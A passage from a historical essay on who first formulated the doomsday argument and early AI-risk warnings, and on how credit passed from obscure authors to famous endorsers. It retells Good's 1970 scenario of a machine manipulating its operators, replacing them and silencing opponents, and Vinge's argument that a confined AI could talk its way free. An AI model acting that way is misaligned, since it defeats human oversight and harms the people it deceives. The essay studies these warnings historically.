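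Bostrom's book dates Nielsen's paper to 1981, which would put it before Carter's lecture and make Nielsen the first to publish by eight years. Leslie and Kopf and colleagues both date it to 1989, with the same journal, volume and pages. Unless Nielsen wrote something earlier that they missed, 1981 is probably an error.

Even with the right year, we can't tell from these references whether Leslie or Nielsen published first. Leslie's article appeared in the third issue of a volume and Nielsen's in the fifth issue of a volume of another periodical, and the two periodicals may have come out at different intervals. Leslie's claim to be first in print therefore depends on his having stated the argument clearly and at length. He didn't insist on that claim himself, writing in 1994 that the argument had reached print through "me and Nielsen".

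### Gott and the Berlin Wall

Gott published a different version in *Nature* on 27 May 1993. He reasoned that if there is nothing special about the moment at which you come across something, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are not in the first or last 2.5 per cent of its life. If 2.5 per cent of its life is over, the remainder is 39 times as long as the past. If 97.5 per cent is over, the remainder is one thirty-ninth as long. So, with 95 per cent confidence, it will last for a further one thirty-ninth to 39 times its present age. For 50 per cent confidence, the limits are a third of its present age and three times that age.

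Gott's favourite example is the Berlin Wall. He saw it in 1969, when it was eight years old, so the rule gives even odds that it would last at least another two years and eight months but no more than another 24 years. It came down 20 years later. According to Olum, the rule gives the human species, which Gott took to be about 200,000 years old, between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Bostrom thinks one must count births instead of years because population has grown so much, and doing so changes the answer. With 60 billion births so far, Gott's rule gives a 75 per cent chance of fewer than 180 billion more. If the population settled at 12 billion people who live for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and humanity would probably end within 1,200 years. The rule therefore implies that the next five thousand years are nearly safe if one counts years, but not if one counts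 births.

It is uncertain whether Gott had the idea in 1969. In the passage of his *Nature* article that Bostrom quotes, Gott says that he saw the Berlin Wall that year and then does the calculation in the present tense, which leaves unclear when he first did it. He has since said that he made the prediction on the spot, but he published it four years after the wall fell, when he already knew that it had worked. A letter from the 1970s, or testimony from someone he told, would make the date much firmer. Even then, he would have predicted only how long a wall would last. Applying the method to the survival of humanity is a further step, and the earliest record of Gott taking it is from 1993.

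By 1993 Gott could easily have learned of the argument from others, since Leslie had published it in several philosophy journals and Carter's original suggestion had, by Carter's own account, circulated widely. But Gott's and Leslie's texts have little in common beyond the conclusion. Leslie's main point is that one must start from an estimate of the dangers. Gott doesn't mention such an estimate, which was the first thing critics attacked, and he explained only afterwards that he had been assuming a particular one. If he had been borrowing from Leslie, he would probably have anticipated the objection. Kopf and colleagues, who had corresponded with both men, called Gott's discovery independent, and so do Bostrom and Olum. They were presumably relying on Gott's word, but the texts support him. He did call his own rule the Copernican anthropic principle, so he was building on Carter's anthropic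 principle of 1974.

Gott and Nielsen both left out the starting estimate, but this is only weak evidence that one had read the other, for the reason given above for Tipler.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

The word "doomsday" appeared earlier in the study of population. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist working in Illinois, and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population over two thousand years. The curve climbs to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date was partly a joke, since an infinite population is impossible. Growth has slowed greatly since the 1960s, and the day has now passed with more than eight billion people alive.

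Von Foerster did not discover the doomsday argument. He drew his conclusion from the trend in population and did not use the idea that a person's place among all human beings is evidence about how many there will be. At most he anticipated the argument, and mainly its name.

He did influence the argument's later form, but only after Carter already had the argument. Carter credits him with the observation that corrected the first mistake in the calculation. On von Foerster's curve, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before but involves twice as many people, so about the same number of people live through each. Carter puts that number at around ten billion. Some ten doublings since our species appeared give the 100 billion past lives he now uses.

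Kopf and colleagues report, on Leslie's authority, that Tipler named the doomsday argument. Carter objected to the word "doom" when they consulted him in 1994, and he still called the title melodramatic in 2022. It is unknown whether Tipler was thinking of von Foerster's article.

### Who gets the credit?

The order of the claimants depends on what counts as being first.

| What counts | Who comes first | What the date rests on |
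|---|---|---|
| First thought along these lines | Gott, 1969 | His own recollection, and only about the Berlin Wall |
| First lecture on humanity's future | Carter, about 1982 or 1983 | Recollections by Carter and Leslie |
| First printed hint | Carter, 1983 | His printed reply to McCrea |
| First statement in print | Leslie or Nielsen, 1989 | The dates of the two publications |
| First clear and full statement in print | Leslie, 1989 | His article and book |

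Carter's lecture has a stronger claim to priority than Turing's and Wiener's typescripts because people who heard it talked about it, which led Leslie to write about it. Yet no one outside the room could check or criticise it. Leslie had to guess how it went, and scholars were still arguing in 2018 about what Carter had meant. Credit for an idea passed on by word of mouth also depends on the honesty of the person who finally publishes it. If Leslie had kept quiet about the rumours, Carter's only evidence would have been one ambiguous sentence in the *Philosophical Transactions* and the memories of his listeners.

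The argument is usually called the "Carter–Leslie" argument, which credits Carter for the lecture and Leslie for the publication. The name fits the history quite well, provided readers don't infer that the two men worked together or discovered the argument separately. It leaves out Tipler, who passed the idea from Carter to Leslie. Kopf and colleagues call it the "Carter-Leslie-Nielsen-Gott" argument, which is more generous but gives equal credit to Leslie, who borrowed the idea, Nielsen, who may have borrowed it, and Gott, who probably discovered it independently.

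The people involved have been unusually polite about priority. Leslie credits Carter, and he fits Merton's observation that followers often press a claim harder than the discoverer does. Carter says only that he first put the argument forward at the Cambridge meeting. He doesn't compare his date with anyone else's, and he soon explains what was wrong with his original version.

Reference works give much the same account. According to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography of research on the far future of the universe, Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s without publishing it, and Leslie was the first to expound it in print. Their agreement is only limited confirmation, because such works depend on what Leslie and the others have written. Historians have done little to check this account. Kragh, a historian of science who has studied the anthropic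 principle, remarked that little is known about how Carter arrived at his ideas or how people first received them.

Bostrom adds two later names, the physicist Stephen Barr and Saar Wilf, who privately convinced him that he too had thought of the argument independently. By then it had appeared in *Nature* and several books, so either man could have heard of it and forgotten, and the only evidence against this is their word. But people do seem to keep reaching the same ideas about this subject. Kopf and colleagues worked out their objection and then found that Leslie had already discussed it, and Olum traces the objection to an earlier critic, Dennis Dieks. Bostrom published two objections to Gott in 1997, and the physicist Carlton Caves independently came up with the same two in 2000.

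McCrea has received credit he didn't earn. *Doomsday rings twice* cites "Carter and McCrea 1983" for the Carter–Leslie argument, as if the two men had written the paper together. The most likely reason is that a catalogue listed everyone whose words appear in the paper. McCrea had only asked a question, and the paper doesn't contain the argument.

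## What did famous endorsements owe to earlier, little-noticed work?

John Leslie gave Brandon Carter full credit for an argument that Leslie had heard about only through rumours. Few others who gave early warnings were credited so scrupulously. The public has usually learned of a danger later, through an endorsement, meaning public support for an existing warning from someone who was famous for other reasons or became famous later. Admirers of the early writers sometimes complain that endorsers get credit for work that others did in obscurity. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how obscure the work was, what the endorser had read and whom the endorser named.

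### How to measure neglect

Reviews, reprints and citations record different kinds of attention. Reviews show that critics noticed a book when it was new. Huzar received plenty of them, so his own generation knew him, though later ones forgot him. Reprints show that a publisher expected people to buy the text again. Citations show that other scholars used it, and researchers can count them year by year across millions of works. But newspapers and novels rarely contain citations, so a count would reveal little about the influence of someone like Butler.

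Citation counts also depend on where one looks. In *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) tried to find every citation of a 1980 article by Eugene Garfield, who created the first large index of scientific citations. In September 2025, Scopus listed 45, Web of Science 93 and Google Scholar 205. After merging the lists and removing errors, they had 214. They then found 20 more in which Garfield cited himself, mostly in his own magazine, which the databases cover badly. A search of Scopus alone would have missed about four in five of the citations.

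Even a complete count of citations doesn't show why authors cited a text. They may have cited it for a passing detail and ignored its main argument, as happened to an article by I. J. Good.

### Good's forgotten proposal

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which had not yet arrived. He published the article in the first volume of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, where few computer scientists were likely to see it. Building on his IBM report on an intelligence explosion from eleven years earlier, Good argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its consequences would be so enormous that people should start an association to consider them. He hoped its members would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

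Good also explained why switching off the power, the remedy Turing had suggested in his 1951 broadcast, might not work. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the machine gradually gets round its operators, relying at first on its reputation for good advice rather than on weapons. It recommends appointing older men who don't worry about losing their jobs, proposes to pay them well, and then replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's motivation, just as they should with politicians.

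In a 2012 online discussion, a reader remarked that nobody had yet cited the article for its account of superintelligent machines, and that a chapter due out that year would be the first to do so. People had noticed the article only because Good had let slip some details of his secret wartime work with Turing.

The surviving evidence mostly supports this. Randell's *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers* (1972) cites the article for its description of the electronic codebreaking machines at Bletchley Park, which were still secret. He quotes Good's technical details and corrects two of them, the initials of the engineer Tommy Flowers and the speed of the machine. In *A Turing Enigma* (2012), Randell called the article the "most startling" of several obscure references to Bletchley in print. He did not mention Good's proposal for an association in either account of what he had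 learned from the article.

But at least one reader remembered more than the codebreaking machine. In a message to fellow historians of computing, Ceruzzi (2022) recalled finding the article in a Kansas City library a year or two after it came out. He also remembered its sequence of generations, which led to a computer that would spontaneously announce "Cogito ergo sum". He did not say that he had ever cited the article for this.

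Other writers knew Good's ideas from his famous 1965 chapter rather than his 1970 article. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which closely follows the chapter's opening sentence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), in which Singularity Institute researchers argued for taking AI seriously, also credited Good's 1965 work. Nobody seems to have counted citations of the 1970 article as carefully as Mir and Ausloos counted Garfield's, so it is safer to say that hardly anyone cited its warning than that nobody did.

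Because people missed Good's article, they had to work out its ideas again. In 1993 Vernor Vinge argued that locking up a superintelligent machine would fail, because it could give its captors helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. His argument is very close to Good's account of a machine and its operators. Associations like the one Good had proposed began to appear around 2000, about thirty years after his proposal, and there is no sign that their founders got the idea from him.

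### Was Good's article premature?

Historians and sociologists of science have proposed several explanations for why some work goes unrecognised and why the wrong people get credit. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed that a discovery is premature, or ahead of its time, if no series of simple logical steps can connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge. He wanted a definition that did more than say nobody had appreciated the discovery, since that would explain nothing.

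Stent's main case is Oswald Avery, who showed in 1944 that genes are made of DNA. Geneticists discussed the result but could do little with it, because most thought DNA was a monotonous molecule, like starch, that could not carry information. At a 1950 symposium marking fifty years of genetics, only one of the 20 essayists gave Avery's discovery more than a passing mention. By 1952 the chemist Erwin Chargaff had shown that the composition of DNA varies from species to species, and a second experiment that pointed to DNA then convinced people almost at once.

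Good's article partly fits. Anybody could follow his steps from a clever machine to a cleverer one, but his starting point, a machine that could rival its designers, had no connection to anything engineers in 1970 knew how to build. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) surveyed experts and began from the view that machines were "still remote" from human thought. DiMarco (2023) notes that Calvin Gotlieb and Allan Borodin, in a 1973 book on the social issues of computing, implicitly dismissed a machine like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. According to Ceruzzi, Good had advised the film's director, which meant that far more people saw his machine in the cinema than read about it in the journal.

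Prematurity can't be the whole explanation, because even a cautious forecast, the 1973 survey, was little noticed. By May 2016, the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery recorded one citation of it. That library covers only part of the literature, but the figure suggests that computer scientists paid little attention to any writing about the distant effects of AI.

Stent thought that scientists may be right to ignore premature claims, and *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later UC Press volume of replies to him, singles out this view. Stent quoted the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose own theory of how gases stick to surfaces had waited decades for acceptance. Polanyi held that science cannot work unless researchers presume that evidence against the accepted view is wrong. This defence is much weaker for warnings, because geneticists who ignore a true discovery for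 eight years lose eight years, while people who ignore a true warning for long enough may lose the chance to act on it. Good had seen this, so he argued from the size of the consequences and not from the likelihood of an early arrival.

### Sleeping beauties

In 2004 the Dutch researcher Anthony van Raan coined the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that goes almost uncited for years and then attracts a burst of attention. The "prince" is the paper whose citation sets off the burst. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) scored the effect without arbitrary thresholds. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For every year up to the most-cited one, they take the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, divide it by the actual number (or by 1 if there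 were none), and add up the results.

Suppose nobody cites a paper for ten years, then ten people cite it in the eleventh. The line rises by one citation a year. The gaps run from 0 to 9 and add up to a score of 45. If the paper had gone uncited for twenty years before its ten citations, it would have scored 95. A paper whose citations rose steadily would score 0.

Ke and colleagues applied this to 22 million papers and found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Among the highest scorers were a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson and a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein and two colleagues, which began to be widely cited in 2002 and 1994 respectively. Einstein's fame evidently did not ensure that his paper was widely cited early on. In about 80 per cent of the thousand most extreme cases, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside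 the paper's own discipline.

Huzar was rediscovered in this way when a historian of environmental risk used his work in an argument with a sociologist. But his work was not a sleeping beauty, one neglected from the start and recognized much later, because he had been famous before he was forgotten. Good's 1970 article was neglected enough to qualify, though it drew little attention when it was rediscovered in 2012. Butler's letter is harder to classify because *Erewhon* kept its argument in circulation.

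*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) reports that the longer a paper goes almost uncited, the less likely it is to attract attention later, and that this chance falls rapidly. The early authors we know about are the ones somebody happened to rediscover. There were probably others, and one of them may have given the first warning.

The idea of the sleeping beauty was itself slow to gain notice. Garfield had coined the term "delayed recognition" for the same thing in the 1980 article that Mir and Ausloos studied. Other people cited that article ten times in the 25 years up to 2004. Van Raan did not cite it when he introduced the term "sleeping beauty", and *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* credits Garfield's pioneering work but lists only articles from 1970, 1989 and 1990.

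### Merton and Stigler on misplaced credit

Merton also thought that when a famous scientist and an unknown one do the same work, together or separately, the famous one gets most of the recognition. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in St Matthew's Gospel that promises more to those who already have. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) gives the example of two joint papers that the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published back to back. Lewontin was already well known to the geneticists who read them. They cited the paper with his name first about 525 times and the one with Hubby's name first about 310 times.

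Merton knew that he was open to the same charge. He admitted that his original 1968 paper drew so heavily on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates that she should have been named as a co-author. *Proper Citation of the Matthew Effect* (Mermin, 2005) replies to two letters in *Physics Today* suggesting that the chemists Louis and Mary Fieser had used the term "Matthew effect" more than two decades before Merton.

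In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler stated the rule that no scientific discovery bears the name of its original discoverer. He called it Stigler's law of eponymy and attributed it to Merton, so that the law would apply to itself. The Fermi paradox fits the law well, because Tsiolkovsky wrote down the objection in the 1930s and said that others were already making it. The "Carter–Leslie" argument is a partial exception.

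Good gets hardly any credit for the proposal of 1970 and too much for an older idea. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the fear that our machines will take over the world as "first formulated" by him, and quotes his chapter as evidence. Butler had set out that fear a century earlier, though not in earnest, and Sara Turing had published her son's lecture about it in 1959. Good's real contribution was narrower. He described the mechanism by which machines might overtake us quickly, in a paragraph that is easy to quote.

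### Russell, Einstein and Szilard's doomsday bomb

On 26 February 1950, in a University of Chicago radio discussion, Leo Szilard described how a hydrogen bomb could kill everyone. If its makers surrounded the bomb with a suitable material, the neutrons it released would make the material radioactive, and the wind would carry the dust round the world. He had calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be enough. Cobalt soon became the standard example of the material, because neutrons turn it into a strong source of radiation that lasts for years.

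On 9 July 1955 Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed a week before his death. Nine other scientists signed it. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race, and they urged governments to renounce war. Szilard was not among them, and the text does not name him.

The evidence suggests that the Russell–Einstein manifesto did not owe its warning to Szilard. The manifesto relies on the American test at Bikini in 1954, whose fallout had poisoned Japanese fishermen. Russell had met the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who studied that fallout, at a BBC programme in the same year. They had in mind the ordinary fallout of a large war, whereas Szilard had warned of a bomb deliberately designed to spread radioactivity. Einstein had also spoken publicly about the danger before Szilard did. On 12 February 1950, two weeks before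 Szilard's broadcast, he said on Eleanor Roosevelt's television programme that radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere, and with it the end of all life on Earth, had come within technical reach. He and Szilard were old friends and could have discussed it before then.

The manifesto leaves out names that Russell had given earlier. He took much of its language from "Man's Peril", a talk he gave on the BBC in December 1954, in which he quoted the physiologist Lord Adrian and the air marshal Sir John Slessor by name. In the manifesto they became "eminent men of science" and "authorities in military strategy". Russell presumably wanted a text that scientists from both sides of the Cold War could sign, and naming two members of the British establishment would not have helped.

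Szilard's warning was not obscure either. Newspapers reported it, and cobalt bombs appeared in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) and in the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). The manifesto added an organisation by calling for a conference of scientists, which first met in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with Szilard attending. The Pugwash conferences gave Soviet and Western scientists a private channel while their governments negotiated the test ban treaty of 1963, though it is hard to say how much the conferences contributed to the treaty.

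### Joy's acknowledgements

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they could reproduce themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials or large factories. He proposed that people give up certain lines of research.

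Joy names his sources. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference, and Kurzweil gave him the proofs of a forthcoming book. It included a passage about people drifting into such dependence on machines that they could no longer switch them off. The passage troubled Joy, and he learned only when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with letter bombs. Joy credits him anyway. He also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler and John Leslie, who he says put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more. He quotes a line from George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a 1997 book named after Butler's letter.

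Almost all of these are books from the previous fifteen years. The argument about dependence that disturbed Joy in Kaczynski's version is essentially the one Butler had made as a joke. So an endorser can be honest about sources and still make an idea seem new to readers, because the people they read had not traced it back either. Kurzweil later looked further back. According to *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good's chapter.

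Joy's essay started a large public argument but did not lead to an institution comparable to Pugwash. He was writing about machines that did not exist, and few of the scientists he asked to stop their work agreed.

### What Hawking and Musk had read

Elon Musk stated his debt to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* himself. In early August 2014, a month after the book was published, he recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he called AI our "biggest existential threat". *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) presents this remark, and a more cautious one by Bill Gates, as following from Bostrom's book. The order of events supports this, at least for Musk.

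Stephen Hawking can't have owed his warning about AI to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had already given it on 1 May 2014, two months before the book came out, in an article for *The Independent* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that machines could repeatedly improve their own design, "as Irving Good realised in 1965", and credited Vinge with the word "singularity". They also named four small institutes working on the problem, including the one Bostrom directed, so Hawking or his co-authors clearly knew of Bostrom's group.

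Far more people remember what Hawking told the BBC that December, that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He added that it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. This is Good's argument, though Hawking didn't name him, and nobody would expect him to in a short interview. Hawking had credited Good in May, but reporters repeated the uncredited BBC remark. That remark is the closest thing here to Merton's Matthew effect, because Hawking added only his fame to the argument.

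Later writers also got the order wrong. After quoting the BBC remark, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) lists Gates, Musk and Steve Wozniak as having "subsequently" issued similar warnings, but Musk had issued his months earlier.

In January 2015 Musk gave ten million dollars for research on AI safety. The foundation now called Coefficient Giving also entered the field, and it was unusually open about the earlier work it drew on. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* recommends Bostrom's book as the most detailed argument for one particular risk, without endorsing the whole book, and records informal discussions with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But Musk also co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and started another AI company in 2023, so the warning was not a simple success for people who wanted less of this technology.

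### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. On 30 May he signed the Statement on AI Risk, organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

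Hinton had known the argument for years. A *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom from November 2015 describes the two men talking at a meeting in London. Hinton expected the technology to be misused but thought such machines were decades away. When Bostrom asked why he carried on with the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

Hinton changed his mind in 2023 because he had concluded that digital systems might learn better than brains do, not because of anything he had read. Thousands of copies of one model can each study something different and then pool the results by exchanging the strengths of their internal connections, while people have to pass on what they know slowly, in words. Turing had expected thinking machines to sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, but Hinton could explain how machines learned from one another and had helped to build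 the systems that did so.

The statement is a single sentence, too short to credit anyone. Its wording resembles the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. "Global priority" is a common enough phrase that this could be a coincidence, but the organisers worked in a field Bostrom had helped to found and may well have had the paper in mind.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. In November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Good had worked on the machine he later described in his neglected article. Governments had been discussing AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the summit might have happened without the statement, but it would have been harder to put extinction on the agenda without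 the signatures.

### Butler's letter returns

Around the start of 2025, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy shared Butler's 1863 letter on social media, and the technology press took it up. On the website TechSpot, Jacobs wrote in *In 1863, one man warned us about AI* that the letter "may contain the first published argument" for halting technological progress to keep machines from dominating humanity. Here the old text helped the campaigner's cause rather than gaining fame from him, because its age suggested that a clear-sighted person could see the danger long before there were computers.

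The claim is defensible because it is hedged with "may". Huzar had earlier proposed a board with the power to forbid dangerous projects, but he feared planetary accidents, not rule by machines. The headline's "warned us" is harder to defend, because Butler told Darwin that the theory was absurd and that he had developed it for fun. Jacobs doesn't mention this, or that Butler, then a sheep farmer, went on to write *Erewhon*. In the comments, one reader noticed the omission and another doubted that Butler had meant the letter literally.

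The letter was also better known than the press coverage implied, since specialists had known of it for decades. It is the first entry in the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), and *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, discusses Butler's view that the machines would probably take good care of us. The press took up the letter after its readers had begun to worry about AI.

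### Endorsements without authors

By late 2026, endorsements were coming from people who governed countries or ran AI companies. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, he warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Earlier that month *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability.

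The self-improvement that Burnham fears is the process Good described at IBM, and the phrase "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi* is Good's, but this doesn't show that anyone involved had read him. Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source, then no longer know that it had one. Official statements seldom include references anyway, so a missing name is very weak evidence about what the drafters had read.

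Altman had been more specific in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. The 2026 proposal takes its measure of how well a model predicts text from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People can still credit a particular technical proposal to someone by name, but the general warning now has too many authors for that.

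### Do endorsers take credit or earn it?

The case against endorsers is that they get attention for other people's thinking. Merton's evidence shows that this happens in science even when nobody intends it. He quotes the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who gave a young Indian colleague, S. K. Roy, 95 per cent of the credit for some experiments on rice, but predicted that people would say either that the research was no good or that Haldane had done it.

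The endorsers discussed here mostly credited their sources. Joy, Musk and Hawking named theirs, and Russell had named his in the broadcast. The names dropped out when somebody shortened the message into a manifesto, an interview or a headline. The omission is usually due to the short format and to later writers who quote the famous version without checking for an older one.

In defense of endorsers, an endorsement can be a contribution of its own. *The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006) starts from the puzzle that scientists keep allocating credit according to the Matthew effect, although even the eminent scientists who benefit from it regard it as a misallocation. One possible reason is that a well-known name helps busy people decide what is worth reading. Merton had moved in this direction in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), whose abstract turns from how the effect distributes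 rewards to what it might do for communication among scientists.

How much an endorsement adds depends on who gives it. Hawking knew a great deal of physics but had no special knowledge of AI, so his endorsement brought attention but little evidence, and people can mistake attention for evidence. Hinton's endorsement brought both. When Bostrom argued that superintelligent machines would be dangerous, a sceptic could reply that nobody knew how to build one. Hinton was among the people best placed to judge that reply. He had previously relied on something like it himself, and he gave it up at some personal sacrifice. The earlier authors could not have supplied that testimony, however well they wrote.

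The endorsers have generally earned the attention, but not the priority that careless writers sometimes give them. Naming the earlier work would also have helped readers find the rest of the argument. Hawking and his co-authors referred readers to Good's 1965 work, which describes the intelligence explosion but does not include his explanation of how a machine might persuade its operators to leave the power on.

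## Does it matter who was first?

On 1 April 2012, the day after Luke Muehlhauser published *AI Risk & Opportunity*, his timeline of early ideas about AI risk, Wei Dai commented that he wasn't sure it had been worth Muehlhauser's time. He explained that most readers there had little interest in history for its own sake, and that learning who first had each idea did little to show what people should do now. A week later he put a searchable copy of the Extropians' messages online, so he must have seen some value in the old texts.

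Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, replied that his assistants had done most of the work. He thought the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" by showing how many people had helped to develop the ideas. He thought it could also improve predictions about how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. He had seen a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him in the old literature, but he found none.

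The timeline only partly traces how these ideas developed. Muehlhauser wrote in its introduction that they "grew and mutated" over decades as they passed from mind to mind, but most entries list one name and one year for each idea, which encourages readers to replace one hero with another. The 1863 entry includes Butler's call for war on the machines but doesn't mention that he later called the theory absurd.

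The old texts offer today's readers no new ideas, but this is less discouraging than it sounds. By 2012 others had rediscovered much of what Good wrote in 1970, so his article would have been more useful to someone who read it earlier.

### Is independent discovery evidence?

Muehlhauser's remark about independence bears on a common argument, that if several people separately reach the same alarming conclusion, it probably has some truth to it. You can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much their agreement should raise your confidence. Suppose that someone who thinks about the question reaches the conclusion with a probability of 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Learning that one such person has reached it should multiply your odds that it is true by 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3. Three people who thought independently multiply them by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. But if two of the three only repeated what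 the third had told them, their agreement adds nothing, and the odds still rise only threefold. If you started out giving the conclusion a 10 per cent chance, three independent thinkers would raise it to 75 per cent, and one thinker with two followers would raise it to 25 per cent.

Many real cases fall in between, because a reader can check an argument before accepting it. Suppose a competent reader who hears the conclusion from someone else accepts it 90% of the time if it is true and 50% of the time if it is false. That reader's agreement multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by 1.8.

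Turing cited *Erewhon*, and Wiener opened his 1959 speech with Butler's prediction that machines would take control. Butler himself didn't believe the prediction, so the three men amount to two experts who had both met the idea in Butler and found it convincing. At 1.8 each, they would multiply the odds by about 3.2, far less than the 27 for three independent witnesses. These figures are invented, and Turing and Wiener had better reasons of their own than an ordinary reader would, but the gap is large enough that some adjustment wouldn't close it.

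In a comment on Muehlhauser's timeline, Dmytry raised a different problem: Muehlhauser had left out all the clever people who doubted the argument, and was "creating a cherry picked set". The objection is serious because people who consider the conclusion and reject it are also evidence. On the figures above, each rejection multiplies the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or one half. Three independent warnings and five independent rejections would together multiply the odds by 27 ÷ 32, which counts slightly against the conclusion.

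Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. Dmytry replied that nobody bothers to criticise a claim until other people promote it. He was mostly right, but there were some early critics. Arthur Samuel responded to Wiener in 1960, and the reviewer in *Household Words* responded to Huzar in 1856. A more serious gap in the record is the people who considered the question briefly, decided the worry was unfounded and went back to work. They had no reason to write anything down, so nobody knows how many there were, and without that number we can't judge how strong the evidence is from a list of people who warned.

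Independent thinkers can also share a mistake. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that scientists who work far apart are still "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". He was describing how science works, but these shared influences also make agreement weaker evidence. Suppose each thinker would reach a conclusion 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false, and there is a one-in-ten chance that something in the mood of the period leads everyone to it either way. Agreement among three thinkers who never met would then multiply the odds that the conclusion is true by about 2.7, instead of 27 without the shared bias. Agreement among ten would hardly change the odds, because ten such thinkers would almost never all agree by themselves, so a shared bias would be a much more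 likely explanation.

Independent discovery shows that an argument is easy to reach from what people know at the time, which can be true of a bad argument too. For example, Gott probably reached the doomsday argument without help from Carter, but Bostrom thinks the argument fails.

### How many multiples should chance produce?

Agreement is also less striking if separate people often hit on the same idea by chance. In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this with a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for an apple on a tree with a thousand apples. Some men grasp an apple that another man is already holding, and some apples are left on the tree.

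If an average of *m* people find each idea, independently of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that exactly *k* people find a particular idea as *m*ᵏ × *e*⁻ᵐ ÷ *k*!, where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! is *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. In Price's orchard *m* is 1, so nobody finds 36.8 per cent of the ideas, one person finds another 36.8 per cent, and two or more people find the remaining 26.4 per cent. Historians never see the ideas that nobody found. Among the rest, the share with two or more finders is 26.4 ÷ 63.2, or about 42 per cent.

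| Average number of finders | Nobody finds it | One person | Two or more | Two or more, among ideas that somebody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 30.3% | 9.0% | 23% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 42% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 59.4% | 69% |

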